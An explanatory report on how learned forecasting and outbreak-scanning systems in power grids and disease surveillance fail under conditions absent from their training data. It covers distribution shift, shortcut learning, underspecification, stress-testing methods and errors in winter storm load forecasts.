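# Blind spots in AI systems for power grids and disease surveillance, and how their failures spread

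## How power grids and disease surveillance use learned systems

A power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage lines and local wires that carries electricity to customers. Disease surveillance is the routine collection of health data by public agencies to detect and track outbreaks. Both depend on estimates. Grid operators schedule power plants to meet expected demand, and epidemiologists assess outbreaks while reports are still coming in. Many of these estimates now come from learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. These systems can fail in conditions their data did not cover, and nobody may notice. The harm depends on what the software is used for and what checks, if any, its output goes through before it affects a decision.

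### Running a grid

A grid stores no electricity except in batteries and reservoirs, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. When consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down slightly and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its standard value (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe). When generation exceeds consumption, the frequency rises. Small swings are harmless, but large ones trip protective devices, which disconnect plants or customers to protect the equipment.

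In July 2026 a power line failed near Washington, DC, and data centres in northern Virginia switched to their own backup supplies in response. PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, lost about 3.1 gigawatts of demand, some 3% of its total, in roughly 30 seconds, according to Сизов (2026), *Обвалена лінія електропередач виявила зростаючу проблему центру обробки даних зі штучним інтелектом*, which retells TechCrunch's reporting. The surplus peaked at 3.49 gigawatts and took another 11 minutes to settle. Lights flickered across the region, but there was no blackout.

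*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists a control room's tasks as forecasting, scheduling, dispatching, collecting data, evaluating the state of the grid and transferring power. The first step is the load forecast, a prediction of how much electricity customers will use. Operators need it early because a large plant can take many hours to start. They use it to decide which plants should run the next day, and they add reserve, which is generating capacity held ready to cover forecast errors and breakdowns. During the day, dispatch software recalculates every few minutes how much each plant should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading a line.

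To find out what the lines are carrying, the control room relies on a state estimator, a program that infers the grid's present condition from imperfect measurements. Meters disagree with one another, and some fail. The estimator therefore looks for the set of voltages *x* that best fits all the readings at once, by minimising

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is the reading of meter *i*, hᵢ(x) is the reading that the laws of electricity would give if the voltages were *x*, and σᵢ is that meter's usual error. A precise meter counts for more than a crude one, and a reading that fits nothing else stands out as probably faulty. The relations between voltages and readings come from physics, so a standard state estimator is ordinary software and not a learned system.

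Its result feeds a further check, based on the N-1 rule that a grid must keep working after the loss of any single component. A program removes each major line and generator in turn from a simulated copy of the grid and tests whether the rest could carry the load. If it could not, the operator changes the dispatch before anything breaks. The rule does not ensure that the grid can withstand several losses at once. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) report in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that PJM had to deal with 16 transmission outages during a derecho (a long-lived front of violent winds) in 2022, while its tools and procedures were geared to one failure and one overload at a time. PJM directed the utility American Electric Power to cut off some customers in advance because the risk of spreading outages had become too high.

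### Learned systems in the control room

Load forecasting is the oldest use of learned systems in power grids. ISO New England, the grid operator for the north-eastern United States, has used neural networks to forecast demand up to seven days ahead for over 20 years. In *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, its chief technologist, Zheng (2025), calls load forecasting the most successful use of machine learning in grid operations and gives the error goal as 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% from June to August. On a hypothetical grid with a demand of 20,000 megawatts, those errors would be 360 and 520 megawatts, about the output of one mid-sized gas plant, which reserves can cover. But a seasonal goal doesn't limit the error on the worst day, which matters most for blackout risk.

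ISO New England also runs a tool that uses the weather forecast to estimate how likely each transmission line is to fail, and alerts operators when the probability rises. Another program uses these probabilities to estimate the chance of a cascade, a chain of failures in which each failed part overloads the next or gives it false information. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, is at an earlier stage there. Zheng describes a pilot chatbot for internal documents and finds that trustworthiness and cyber security are still obstacles to using generative AI in grid operations.

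The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the Texas electric load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers whose demand can change quickly. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead and update every hour. Each tool averages the results of seven models, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. Averaging reduces the errors of individual models, but it cannot remove an error that all seven share because they learned from the same history. This is presumably one reason extreme weather has a separate model.

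Most other uses in ERCOT's paper are proposals, such as predicting plant breakdowns, speeding up the calculations that keep dispatch within safe limits, and warning operators when the weather makes a large forecast error more likely.

PJM's results up to 2024 were less encouraging. Its staff built a model to forecast the power that flows between PJM and its neighbours. The model did very well in tests on some of the connections, but PJM dropped it because nobody had time to evaluate and maintain it. A second model was used to find, among the tickets that utilities file about equipment outages, those in which new equipment was about to go live. The text had to be prepared differently for each company, so PJM left the job to people. A third project, prompted by the 2022 storm, proposed a method for choosing which customers to disconnect when several lines overload together, with a learned component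 that generated alternative choices. The method passed its tests, but PJM staff concluded in an internal discussion that an operator would still have to verify each plan before it went out. These projects were held back mostly by upkeep and procedure, and only rarely by poor accuracy.

Since then the California grid operator, CAISO, has gone further. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes language-model agents that CAISO uses daily to review outage requests, which owners file before taking a plant or line out of service. More than 500 requests for generators and 200 for transmission equipment arrive each day, and reviewing them takes staff about 40 hours. Every night the agents check over 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Other agents answer questions about operating procedures and monitor critical outages as conditions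 change. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the product. The article does not report how many problems the agents failed to flag, a count that matters because a request with a missed problem looks the same as one with no problem.

Electricity companies also have a financial reason to use AI. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports savings at two US companies: $20 million from optimising dispatch and up to $100,000 an hour from better forecasting. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, says in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* that it uses AI to find equipment problems early and improve inspections. The New York Power Authority has used AI to analyse drone data for managing vegetation. The US Department of Energy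 is funding more AI, including tools that support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

Nearly all the systems in this list give advice, in the form of forecasts, warnings and reports, and people decide what to do with it. Devices and programs that follow fixed rules have traditionally handled the automatic actions on a grid, such as tripping an overloaded line within a fraction of a second. A load forecast is also advice, but scheduling software takes it as input, and an operator who approves the resulting schedule may not have examined the forecast. Zheng sketches a framework in which load, wind and solar forecasts would all feed into capacity analysis, network security and market operations. In such a framework, a forecast can influence many decisions without having formal authority over any of them, so a system's safety depends only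 partly on how much authority an operator grants it.

### How health agencies follow disease

Disease surveillance has no equivalent of the frequency meter. Nobody can measure the number of infected people directly, so agencies combine several partial views.

The traditional source of disease surveillance data is the case report. Doctors and laboratories must by law notify the health department of certain diseases, such as measles. Before a case is counted, the patient has to feel ill enough to seek care, a doctor has to order the right test, a laboratory has to run it, and the result has to pass from the local health department to the state and then the national agency. Each step takes time, often days and sometimes weeks. Many mild infections are never counted because the patient doesn't seek care. The reports that reach the national agency are comparatively trustworthy, and agencies use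 them as ground truth, the confirmed facts against which they can later check faster, rougher signals.

Emergency rooms are one source of data for disease surveillance. Hospitals send patients' complaints to health departments, where software counts the visits that mention symptoms such as fever with cough. The data arrive within about a day, but a fever can have many causes. Wastewater is another source. Laboratories measure genetic material from viruses in sewage, which includes traces from people who never see a doctor, but it is hard to estimate the number of infected people from the concentration. Event-based surveillance looks for outbreaks in news, rumours and other unstructured reports. It can detect an unusual illness in a distant town before any laboratory identifies it, but it also picks up many false reports.

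Because reports trickle in, the latest week always looks quieter than it was. A nowcast corrects for this by estimating the present level of disease before all reports have arrived. In its simplest form it divides the number of reports so far, *n*, by the share *p* that had usually arrived at the same point in past weeks:

estimated total = n / p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 reports have arrived and that 60% usually arrive by this day. The nowcast is then 500 cases. If clinics are short of staff and have sent only 40% of their reports, the true total is 750, but the nowcast is still 500, an ordinary figure for the season. Because the expected share, *p*, comes from past data, even this one-line formula is a small learned system, and it fails as larger ones do when conditions differ from that data. Practical nowcasts use more elaborate statistics and attach a margin of error,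 but that margin is also based on past delays.

### States turn to outbreak scanners

The most visible recent growth of learned systems in American public health has been in event-based surveillance, and it began with a shortage of information. In 2025 the US government started to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO) and cut nearly 2,000 jobs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Scientific American's *Trump’s Health Cuts Leave States with Gaping Holes in Disease Surveillance* describes how states tried to replace the information they had lost.

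Massachusetts turned to BEACON, a disease surveillance system that researchers at Boston University and Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2025 (Stanton, 2025, *BEACON Launches Today, Delivering AI-powered Global Disease Surveillance*). BEACON scans news in local languages for signs of outbreaks, from bird flu in the United States to Ebola abroad. It runs on its own language model, PandemIQ Llama, which Boston University describes as specially trained to analyse outbreaks and write reports. A network of human experts then assesses whether a signal points to a real risk.

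Illinois uses software from BlueDot that scans public officials' comments, livestock health reports and other sources worldwide. The state's health director worries about O'Hare airport in Chicago, with some reason, because a traveller who died of Lassa fever in neighbouring Iowa had come into contact with 180 people. Govly's *BlueDot Catalog Requisition* (2025), a purchasing record from December, shows that the Illinois health department placed an order for $98,010, but it doesn't specify the product.

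Illinois officials have other sources besides BlueDot. They read a weekly outbreak report from Brown University, and the state has joined the WHO's outbreak response network, which gives it direct access to early warnings, according to CMM's *Illinois Joins the WHO’s Global Outbreak Response Network*. Illinois also helped shape the US Disease Tracker, a platform where states share data they have validated themselves. ASTHO's *Building the US Disease Tracker* (2026) does not present it as a learned system. These sources may alert officials to outbreaks that BlueDot misses, but how much they help is hard to judge, because several of them may draw on the same news reports and the same few laboratories.

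As on the grid, the output is advice. Officials decide whether to close a school or quarantine a passenger after an alert from BEACON or BlueDot, usually once laboratory tests are done. But the scanner automatically filters out most of the articles it scans, thousands of them a day. Experts see false alarms and can correct them, but if the scanner wrongly filters out an article, they won't know unless they hear of the outbreak some other way.

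The cuts have led states to rely more on learned tools, and they also make those tools harder to check. An agency needs the slower official counts to find out, months later, whether its fast learned tools were right. Nearly half of the CDC databases that used to get routine updates stopped or delayed them in 2025, a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found, and nine out of ten of those affected tracked vaccinations or vaccine-preventable diseases (HealthDay's *Breakdown In Federal Health Tracking Leaves U.S. Vulnerable To Outbreaks, Pandemics* (2026) summarises the results).

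### Blind spots and silent errors

A blind spot is a set of conditions under which a learned system is wrong without any warning in its output and without its operators knowing. A silent error is a single wrong output that looks normal and triggers no alarm. The nowcast of 500 cases was a silent error, and it came from a blind spot for weeks in which clinics report late for a new reason. A blind spot can exist for years without consequences if the conditions never arise.

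Going back to conventional programs would not remove the risk of silent errors, which also occur without learned systems. ERCOT has used a rule-based program to check its real-time market prices, and some faults could go undetected for over six months. Most of the odd prices came from incorrect data entering the dispatch software.

Blind spots can look the same to operators as other problems, so the invented examples below separate them by cause. In each one, a load forecast is far too low or an outbreak scanner misses a cluster of cases.

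| Cause | The load forecast is too low | The scanner misses a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spot | Many homes have switched to electric heating since the training data ended, and the first hard frost arrives | Local newspapers use a folk name for the disease that hardly occurs in the training text |
| Software bug | After the clocks change, the program pairs each hour's temperature with the wrong hour's demand | A faulty date filter discards every article from one country |
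| Known limitation | The documentation warns against relying on the model below −15 °C, but the operator adds too little reserve | The supplier lists a language that the scanner cannot read, and the agency's human reader is on leave |
| Attack | An intruder raises the readings in the temperature feed | Someone floods the scanner's sources with forged stories that bury the real ones |

Bugs, blind spots and attacks need different remedies. A programmer can find a bug by comparing the code with what it should do. A blind spot may not show up in the code, because the code does what its developers intended. The fault is a mismatch between the training data and the present world, and only a test under the right conditions will reveal it. An attack calls for security measures, although a clever attacker may well look for a blind spot to exploit. Walter and colleagues also list the poisoning of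 training data among the risks for PJM, and an attacker who successfully poisons the data creates a blind spot on purpose.

A known limitation is often a blind spot that someone has found, and people can plan around it once they know about it. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs the Boston University centre where BEACON is based, says openly that it cannot replicate the WHO's information from 194 member countries, and a state that hears this can look for other sources. In power grids, weekday peak demand in PJM's area ran 10.4% below normal on average between March and May 2020, during the pandemic. Walter and colleagues cite this as a case in which the assumptions behind a model can stop holding. A forecast fitted to earlier springs would have been too high at first, but meters record actual demand within the day, so an attentive operator would have found the blind spot almost at once. How long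 a blind spot can go unnoticed depends largely on how long ground truth takes to arrive, and in disease surveillance it rarely arrives that fast.

### The incident record

A search of news coverage from 2026 found no large blackout that officials have attributed to a learned system. The search did not cover earlier years, incident databases or missed epidemics. Software has contributed to blackouts before, including the 2003 blackout in North America, but that case involved ordinary alarm software rather than a learned system.

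Some headlines about AI and infrastructure suggest more than the facts support. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports what bank executives and security officials told Congress about a run of outages at American banks, airlines and large technology companies in November 2026. They said organisations had overloaded their own systems by rushing out too many security updates at once, for fear of attackers equipped with AI. No learned system had made a wrong prediction, and none of the outages listed was a failure of a power grid or of disease surveillance. *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned the same month that a future deliberate attack, aided by AI, could cause a major brownout. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicts that misconfigured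 AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, but its press release gives no method for the forecast.

The lack of an official finding is only weak evidence that learned systems have done no harm. Investigators can blame a system only if there is a record of what it did. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said most utilities would be unable to reconstruct an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. Blaming a system for a missed epidemic is even harder, because someone would have to show that a usable report existed, that the scanner missed it, and that an earlier alert would have changed what officials did.

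Regulators are only now asking where utilities use these systems. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI, according to Utility Dive. The order's definition of an AI system covers any program that makes predictions, so even a decades-old load forecast could qualify. One of the dangers the commission names is "functional brittleness", which is close to the idea of a blind spot.

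## Testing a model on conditions its training data did not contain

The usual test of a machine-learning model is poorly suited to finding blind spots. Developers collect past data, set aside a random part of it, fit the model to the rest and measure its errors on the part they set aside. This detects a model that has merely memorised its examples. But both parts come from the same years, places and instruments, so a good score only predicts good results on more data of the same kind. If the data include no week in which clinics reported late, the test can't show how the model handles late reports.

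### Three ways the data can change

Write *x* for the inputs a model receives, such as temperature and time of day, and *y* for the outcome it predicts, such as demand. Then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, p(y) how often each outcome occurs, and p(y|x) how likely each outcome is for a given input. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, the joint probability of inputs and outcomes splits in two equivalent ways:

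p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Distribution shift means that p(x, y) differs between the training data and live use. The kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and outputs, p(y|x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. A load-forecasting model faces the same problem on the first 42-degree day in its region. People may use air conditioning as the earlier pattern would suggest, but the model has no examples at that temperature and has to extrapolate.

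In a label shift, the frequency of outcomes, p(y), changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. In an invented example, a program that flags emergency-room visits as probable influenza finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other visits. In a winter week with 200 influenza cases among 1,000 visits, it flags 180 true cases and 40 others, so its positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are real) is 82%. In a summer week with 10 cases among 1,000 visits, it flags 9 true cases and about 50 others. Its positive predictive value drops to 15% only because influenza is less common.

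In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|x), changes, so the same input leads to a different outcome. For example, after many homes switch to electric heating, a temperature of −5 °C brings more electricity demand than it used to. This kind of shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs look familiar. A program can compare today's temperatures with past ones at any time, but it needs ground truth, in this case measured demand, to detect that the same temperature now has a different effect. Drift monitoring depends on ground truth partly for this reason.

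The kind of shift also depends on the model's inputs. If the share of electrically heated homes were an input to the forecast, the same change would count as a covariate shift. Real changes usually combine more than one kind of shift, and according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), measurements on a finite sample cannot prove which kind made a model worse. The categories are more useful for planning tests than for explaining failures.

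### Shortcut learning

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't reliably connected to it elsewhere. A well-known demonstration is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

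The network got its high score largely by telling the hospitals apart. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by hospital alone scores 0.861. Within each hospital, where that cue is useless, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733. Another network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from either one. It could do this from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, or from most other parts of the image.

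Zech and colleagues then created the shortcut on purpose. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there have wide margins of error, and two of the five comparisons in the main study showed no clear drop. Still, the experiment changed only one thing, and the resulting model did better on the usual test but worse elsewhere.

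A surveillance model could pick up the same kind of cue. If it were trained on emergency-room notes from several states, and one hospital chain happened to operate where influenza was worst, the chain's note template would predict influenza until the next flu season began somewhere else.

### Underspecification

Any model that learns from the same data will probably pick up a shortcut as strong as the one in the X-rays. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a less predictable fault, which it calls underspecification. Many different models can fit the data and pass the test equally well, and arbitrary choices during training determine which one the developer gets.

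Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* that a patient stays infectious. Like the nowcast formula, it is a small learned system. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

and the case counts reveal only this difference. Take two invented fits, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and match the early counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which comes to 30% for the first fit and 4.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of fits whose peaks are orders of magnitude apart, and they could move the forecast just by changing the first guess for *D* from which the fitting program started. More tests on early counts won't settle the matter. Measurements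 of how long patients stay infectious would.

Neural networks have far more unknowns. The same team trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary test hardly predicted its score on the pixelated images. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera that was missing from their training data.

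Passing a stress test is therefore evidence about the trained model that was tested, and weaker evidence about the training procedure that produced it. An operator who refits a load forecasting model every season should repeat the tests each time, because each refit produces a new model.

### Newer and larger models

These networks are small by today's standards. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same faults in newer models, sometimes in a milder form, but those studies covered medical images, speech and text, so they are not direct evidence about grid or surveillance systems.

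Pathology has the longest series of tests. Its foundation models, large models that others adapt to particular tasks, learn from images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from, and when they got a cancer type wrong, they tended to give the type seen in other images from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later comparison of 20 models. None was fully robust, although those with more training data generally did better. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that foundation models were more robust than older networks, but that mid-sized ones did at least as well as the largest. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026),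 extra training aimed at differences in stains and scanners improved every model. This is a real advance, but the method requires someone to know which differences matter.

Studies of brain scans suggest why a bigger model isn't enough. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, could predict where a scan came from using an untrained network, and even more accurately from the raw image shrunk to 12 points a side. The cue is in the data, where any model can use it. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested eight kinds of image features on a simple task, recognising the type of MRI scan. Every kind worked within a single dataset, but most failed when they trained a classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on a seventeenth. Two models trained on scans of many organs did transfer, while two that specialised in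 brains did no better than an untrained network. In this test, training on a wider range of scans seems to have helped more than training on scans closer to the task.

General-purpose models also take shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) took 175 medical questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the accompanying picture, and gave them to models with the picture removed. GPT-5 scored 37.7%, where guessing would give 20%. For 40 questions, they instead replaced the picture with one that made a different option correct, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read, and newer generations of models did improve in the tests. The problem persisted in open models a year later. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report average accuracy of 62.6%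 on medical image questions with the image and 54.0% without it.

Model size has mixed effects. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared language models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that shared training data. The smallest followed accidental patterns most consistently, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian, but all three had learned them. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that when copies of a model are trained from different random seeds, their predictions converge late in training if the model is large, but never do if it is small. Convergence was weaker on rare words, however, and blind spots are most likely in rare cases. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six copies of a speech recogniser differed by 0.04 percentage points in word errors on familiar recordings and by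 8.57 on others, and the copy that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the others.

### A test procedure

Testers must first decide how to divide the data. A random split of hourly records can put two o'clock on a heat-wave afternoon into the training data and three o'clock into the test, where the model only has to repeat the value from the hour before. Testers should hold out whole heat waves or outbreaks, then whole regions, and finally the most recent years. The last split imitates actual use, since a model in service always predicts a period later than its training data. The held-out groups may need to be smaller than an institution. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different makers, and a neural network told their X-rays apart without error. These splits expose many shortcuts, but only if the cue the model relies on differs between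 the groups. They cannot test conditions that are missing from the whole archive, and they lose their value when developers keep adjusting a model until it passes.

Next, testers break the results down by subgroup, because an average can hide rare errors. For example, a hypothetical load forecast that is off by 15% on three days of the year and by 1.9% on the other 362 has an average error of 2.0%, which doesn't reveal the three bad days. Useful groups include holidays, temperature bands and hours of heavy solar output for a grid, and languages, age groups and rural clinics for disease surveillance. Testers can only check groups that someone thought of and recorded, and small groups give noisy results. D'Amour and colleagues tested a skin-disease model by skin type and had only 109 images of one type, too few for a reliable finding.

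Replaying past crises tests the whole chain of inputs under strain. The model must learn only from data that existed before the crisis and receive only the information available at the time, such as the weather forecast issued that morning rather than the temperatures that followed, or case counts as first reported rather than as later corrected. Otherwise the replay is easier than the crisis was. A replay can reveal that several inputs go wrong together, as when a storm damages weather stations and power lines at once. But there are few crises to replay, and the people who built the model know how they turned out, which makes it tempting to keep the version that happens to handle 2020 well.

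Simulation extends the list to events that have never happened. Testers can raise the temperature in a real record beyond anything observed, delay half the clinic reports, or run a physical model of the grid with a line missing. They can also change one input that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the reporting hospital, and see whether the answer changes. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) strengthens the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data step by step and measures how much predictions worsen. Some evidence suggests that artificial tests predict real weaknesses. Luu and Tuchinov note that the brain-scan model that was steadiest under simulated image faults in an earlier study was also one of the two that transferred to new datasets. But a simulator contains only what its builders understand. If nobody knows how customers will behave in a week-long blackout, the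 simulation will rely on a guess.

The last step is to pay people to find errors, especially those the model makes with confidence. Checking random outputs is impractical when the important cases are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost) considers a filter for hateful web pages, which make up less than 0.1% of the web. If the filter is right 95% of the time, a checker has to read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the filter passed as harmless. Checking the thousands of articles an outbreak scanner discards each day is difficult for the same reason. Checking only the cases where the model is unsure takes less work, but it misses the errors the model makes with confidence.

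Attenberg and colleagues instead asked online workers to submit pages that would fool the filter, and paid a bonus of up to 50 cents that rose with the filter's confidence in its mistake. The filter was wrong on 27% of these submissions, compared with 9% of pages in a sample spread evenly over its confidence scores. For a second filter, which looked for adult content, the figures were more than 25% and 16%. The model was completely confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. These errors also formed patterns that another model could learn, so most were blind spots rather than isolated oddities. An early version of the scheme failed because workers sent in harmless pages that the filter had flagged, which are easier to find. An agency that wants to find missed outbreak reports should therefore pay only for those.

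Later work has partly automated the search. *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) starts from known confident errors and has a language model or crowdworkers extrapolate to similar ones. Either way, the method works only if someone can recognise the right answer. A reader can tell that an article describes an outbreak, but no one can say what demand would have been on an imaginary day, so the method suits systems that scan articles for outbreaks better than those that forecast load. It also does not give an error rate, because people hunting for failures do not choose a representative sample of cases.

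### What a clean record proves

To estimate a failure rate, testers have to count independent trials. Before they start, they should define a failure, for example a forecast error larger than the reserve. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible at the 95% level:

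p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is accurate for large *n* and slightly too high for small *n*. For ten heat-wave days without a failure, the short formula gives an upper limit of 30% on the failure rate, and the exact one gives 26%. The true rate may well be much lower, but a model that failed on one heat-wave day in four would still have a 5.6% chance of getting through all ten without a failure. Lowering the limit below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or about 30 years of testing at ten heat-wave days a year.

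Even this limit is too low if the trials depend on each other. Ten days that belong to two long heat waves are closer to two trials than to ten, and for two trials the limit is 78%. In a real example from Zech and colleagues, a network identified all 449 emergency-department X-rays in a test, and the 95% interval for its accuracy still started at 99.18%. They used a two-sided interval, which is a little wider than the formula here gives. The images came from one hospital, so the interval does not cover any other.

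Simulated trials are easy to run, and 3,000 of them would lower the limit on the failure rate to 0.1%. But that limit is for failures in the simulator, and it applies to the real grid only to the extent that the simulator resembles it.

### Conditions nobody thought of

The failures that matter most may come from conditions that nobody thought to test, and no procedure can list all of these in advance. Few people testing a load forecast in 2019 would have included a spring in which offices closed for months.

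Testers can cover some conditions missing from the training data by simulating their effects, without having to guess the causes. Without foreseeing a pandemic, they could have tested how a forecast responds to a lasting 10% drop in weekday demand. Inputs can go missing, arrive late, move outside their usual range or stop moving together, and a fairly short list of such disturbances covers many causes.

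The more general reply is that tests can map where a model has evidence behind it, even if they cannot describe what lies beyond. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a concept note for the US standards institute NIST, mention plant-monitoring systems that watch for changes "outside verified regions of validity". With invented results, a map for a load forecast might look like this:

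| Conditions | Independent test events | Failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks | 400 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Heat waves | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Hard frosts | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Hard frost on a public holiday | 0 | none observed | 100% |

The last row marks conditions where the operator has no evidence of how the model will perform and needs another basis for the decision, such as more reserve or a simpler forecast. The model won't necessarily fail there. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs in live use can use the same boundaries.

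Testers can sometimes learn a little about conditions missing from their data. Luu and Tuchinov measured whether a model represents the difference between two types of scan in the same way from one dataset to the next. The measure needs no data from the new dataset, so they could use it to rank models in advance. A high rank doesn't guarantee that a model will work at a new hospital.

More testing of the same kind cannot fix one weakness in the map. Its rows are conditions that somebody chose to record, and a concept shift can make a row wrong without changing its label. For example, the three clean frosts in the table were recorded when customers heated their homes with gas. After homes switch to electric heating, a frost at the same temperature belongs in the row with no evidence.

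## Finding blind spots in grid forecasts and grid control

A grid's learned tools form a chain. A weather model predicts the temperature, a load model uses that to forecast demand, and dispatch software uses the demand forecast to set instructions for power plants. An error in one tool's output becomes part of the next tool's input, so testers need to find where an error began as well as how large it became. They also need to run the older method on the same bad days, since it has blind spots too.

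### Load forecasts in winter storms

Nearly all load forecasts count as learned systems, whether they use a plain regression or a neural network, because engineers fit them to past demand. Winter storms have exposed large errors in these forecasts.

Winter Storm Elliott froze most of the eastern United States just before Christmas 2022. In Charleston, West Virginia, the temperature fell from 7 °C to −16 °C in six hours. Such a fast drop raises demand because home heating struggles to keep up, according to the inquiry by FERC (the US energy regulator) and NERC (which oversees the reliability of North American grids). Most of the grid operators examined forecast too little demand for 23 and 24 December. The worst day-ahead forecast was 11.6% too low, Power Magazine reports.

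PJM's error depended on how early it made the forecast. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'* reports that PJM's first estimate of the peak on 23 December, made days ahead, was 14% too low. The American Public Power Association gives a forecast of about 127,000 megawatts, presumably a later one, which was nearly 7% below the actual demand of about 136,000. Slides by Sotkiewicz show that PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. on 24 December, made about 26 hours earlier, was 8.62% too low. Operators have records of many cold days and many Christmas weekends but few days that were both, the same kind of gap as the frosty public holiday in the invented map above.

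A seasonal forecast by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, shows how such gaps arise. TVA fits 24 regressions, one for each hour of the day, to the last three years of demand and temperature. It then applies them to temperatures going back to 1960 to estimate how much electricity today's customers would have used in each past cold spell. TVA therefore has only three years of evidence about how customers respond to weather, and if those winters were mild, it has to extrapolate the response to severe cold. The models also assumed that the worst cold comes in January, but TVA's record winter peak came on 23 December. At 33,425 megawatts, it was 10% above the forecast for a normal winter but below the extreme-winter forecast of 34,363 megawatts.

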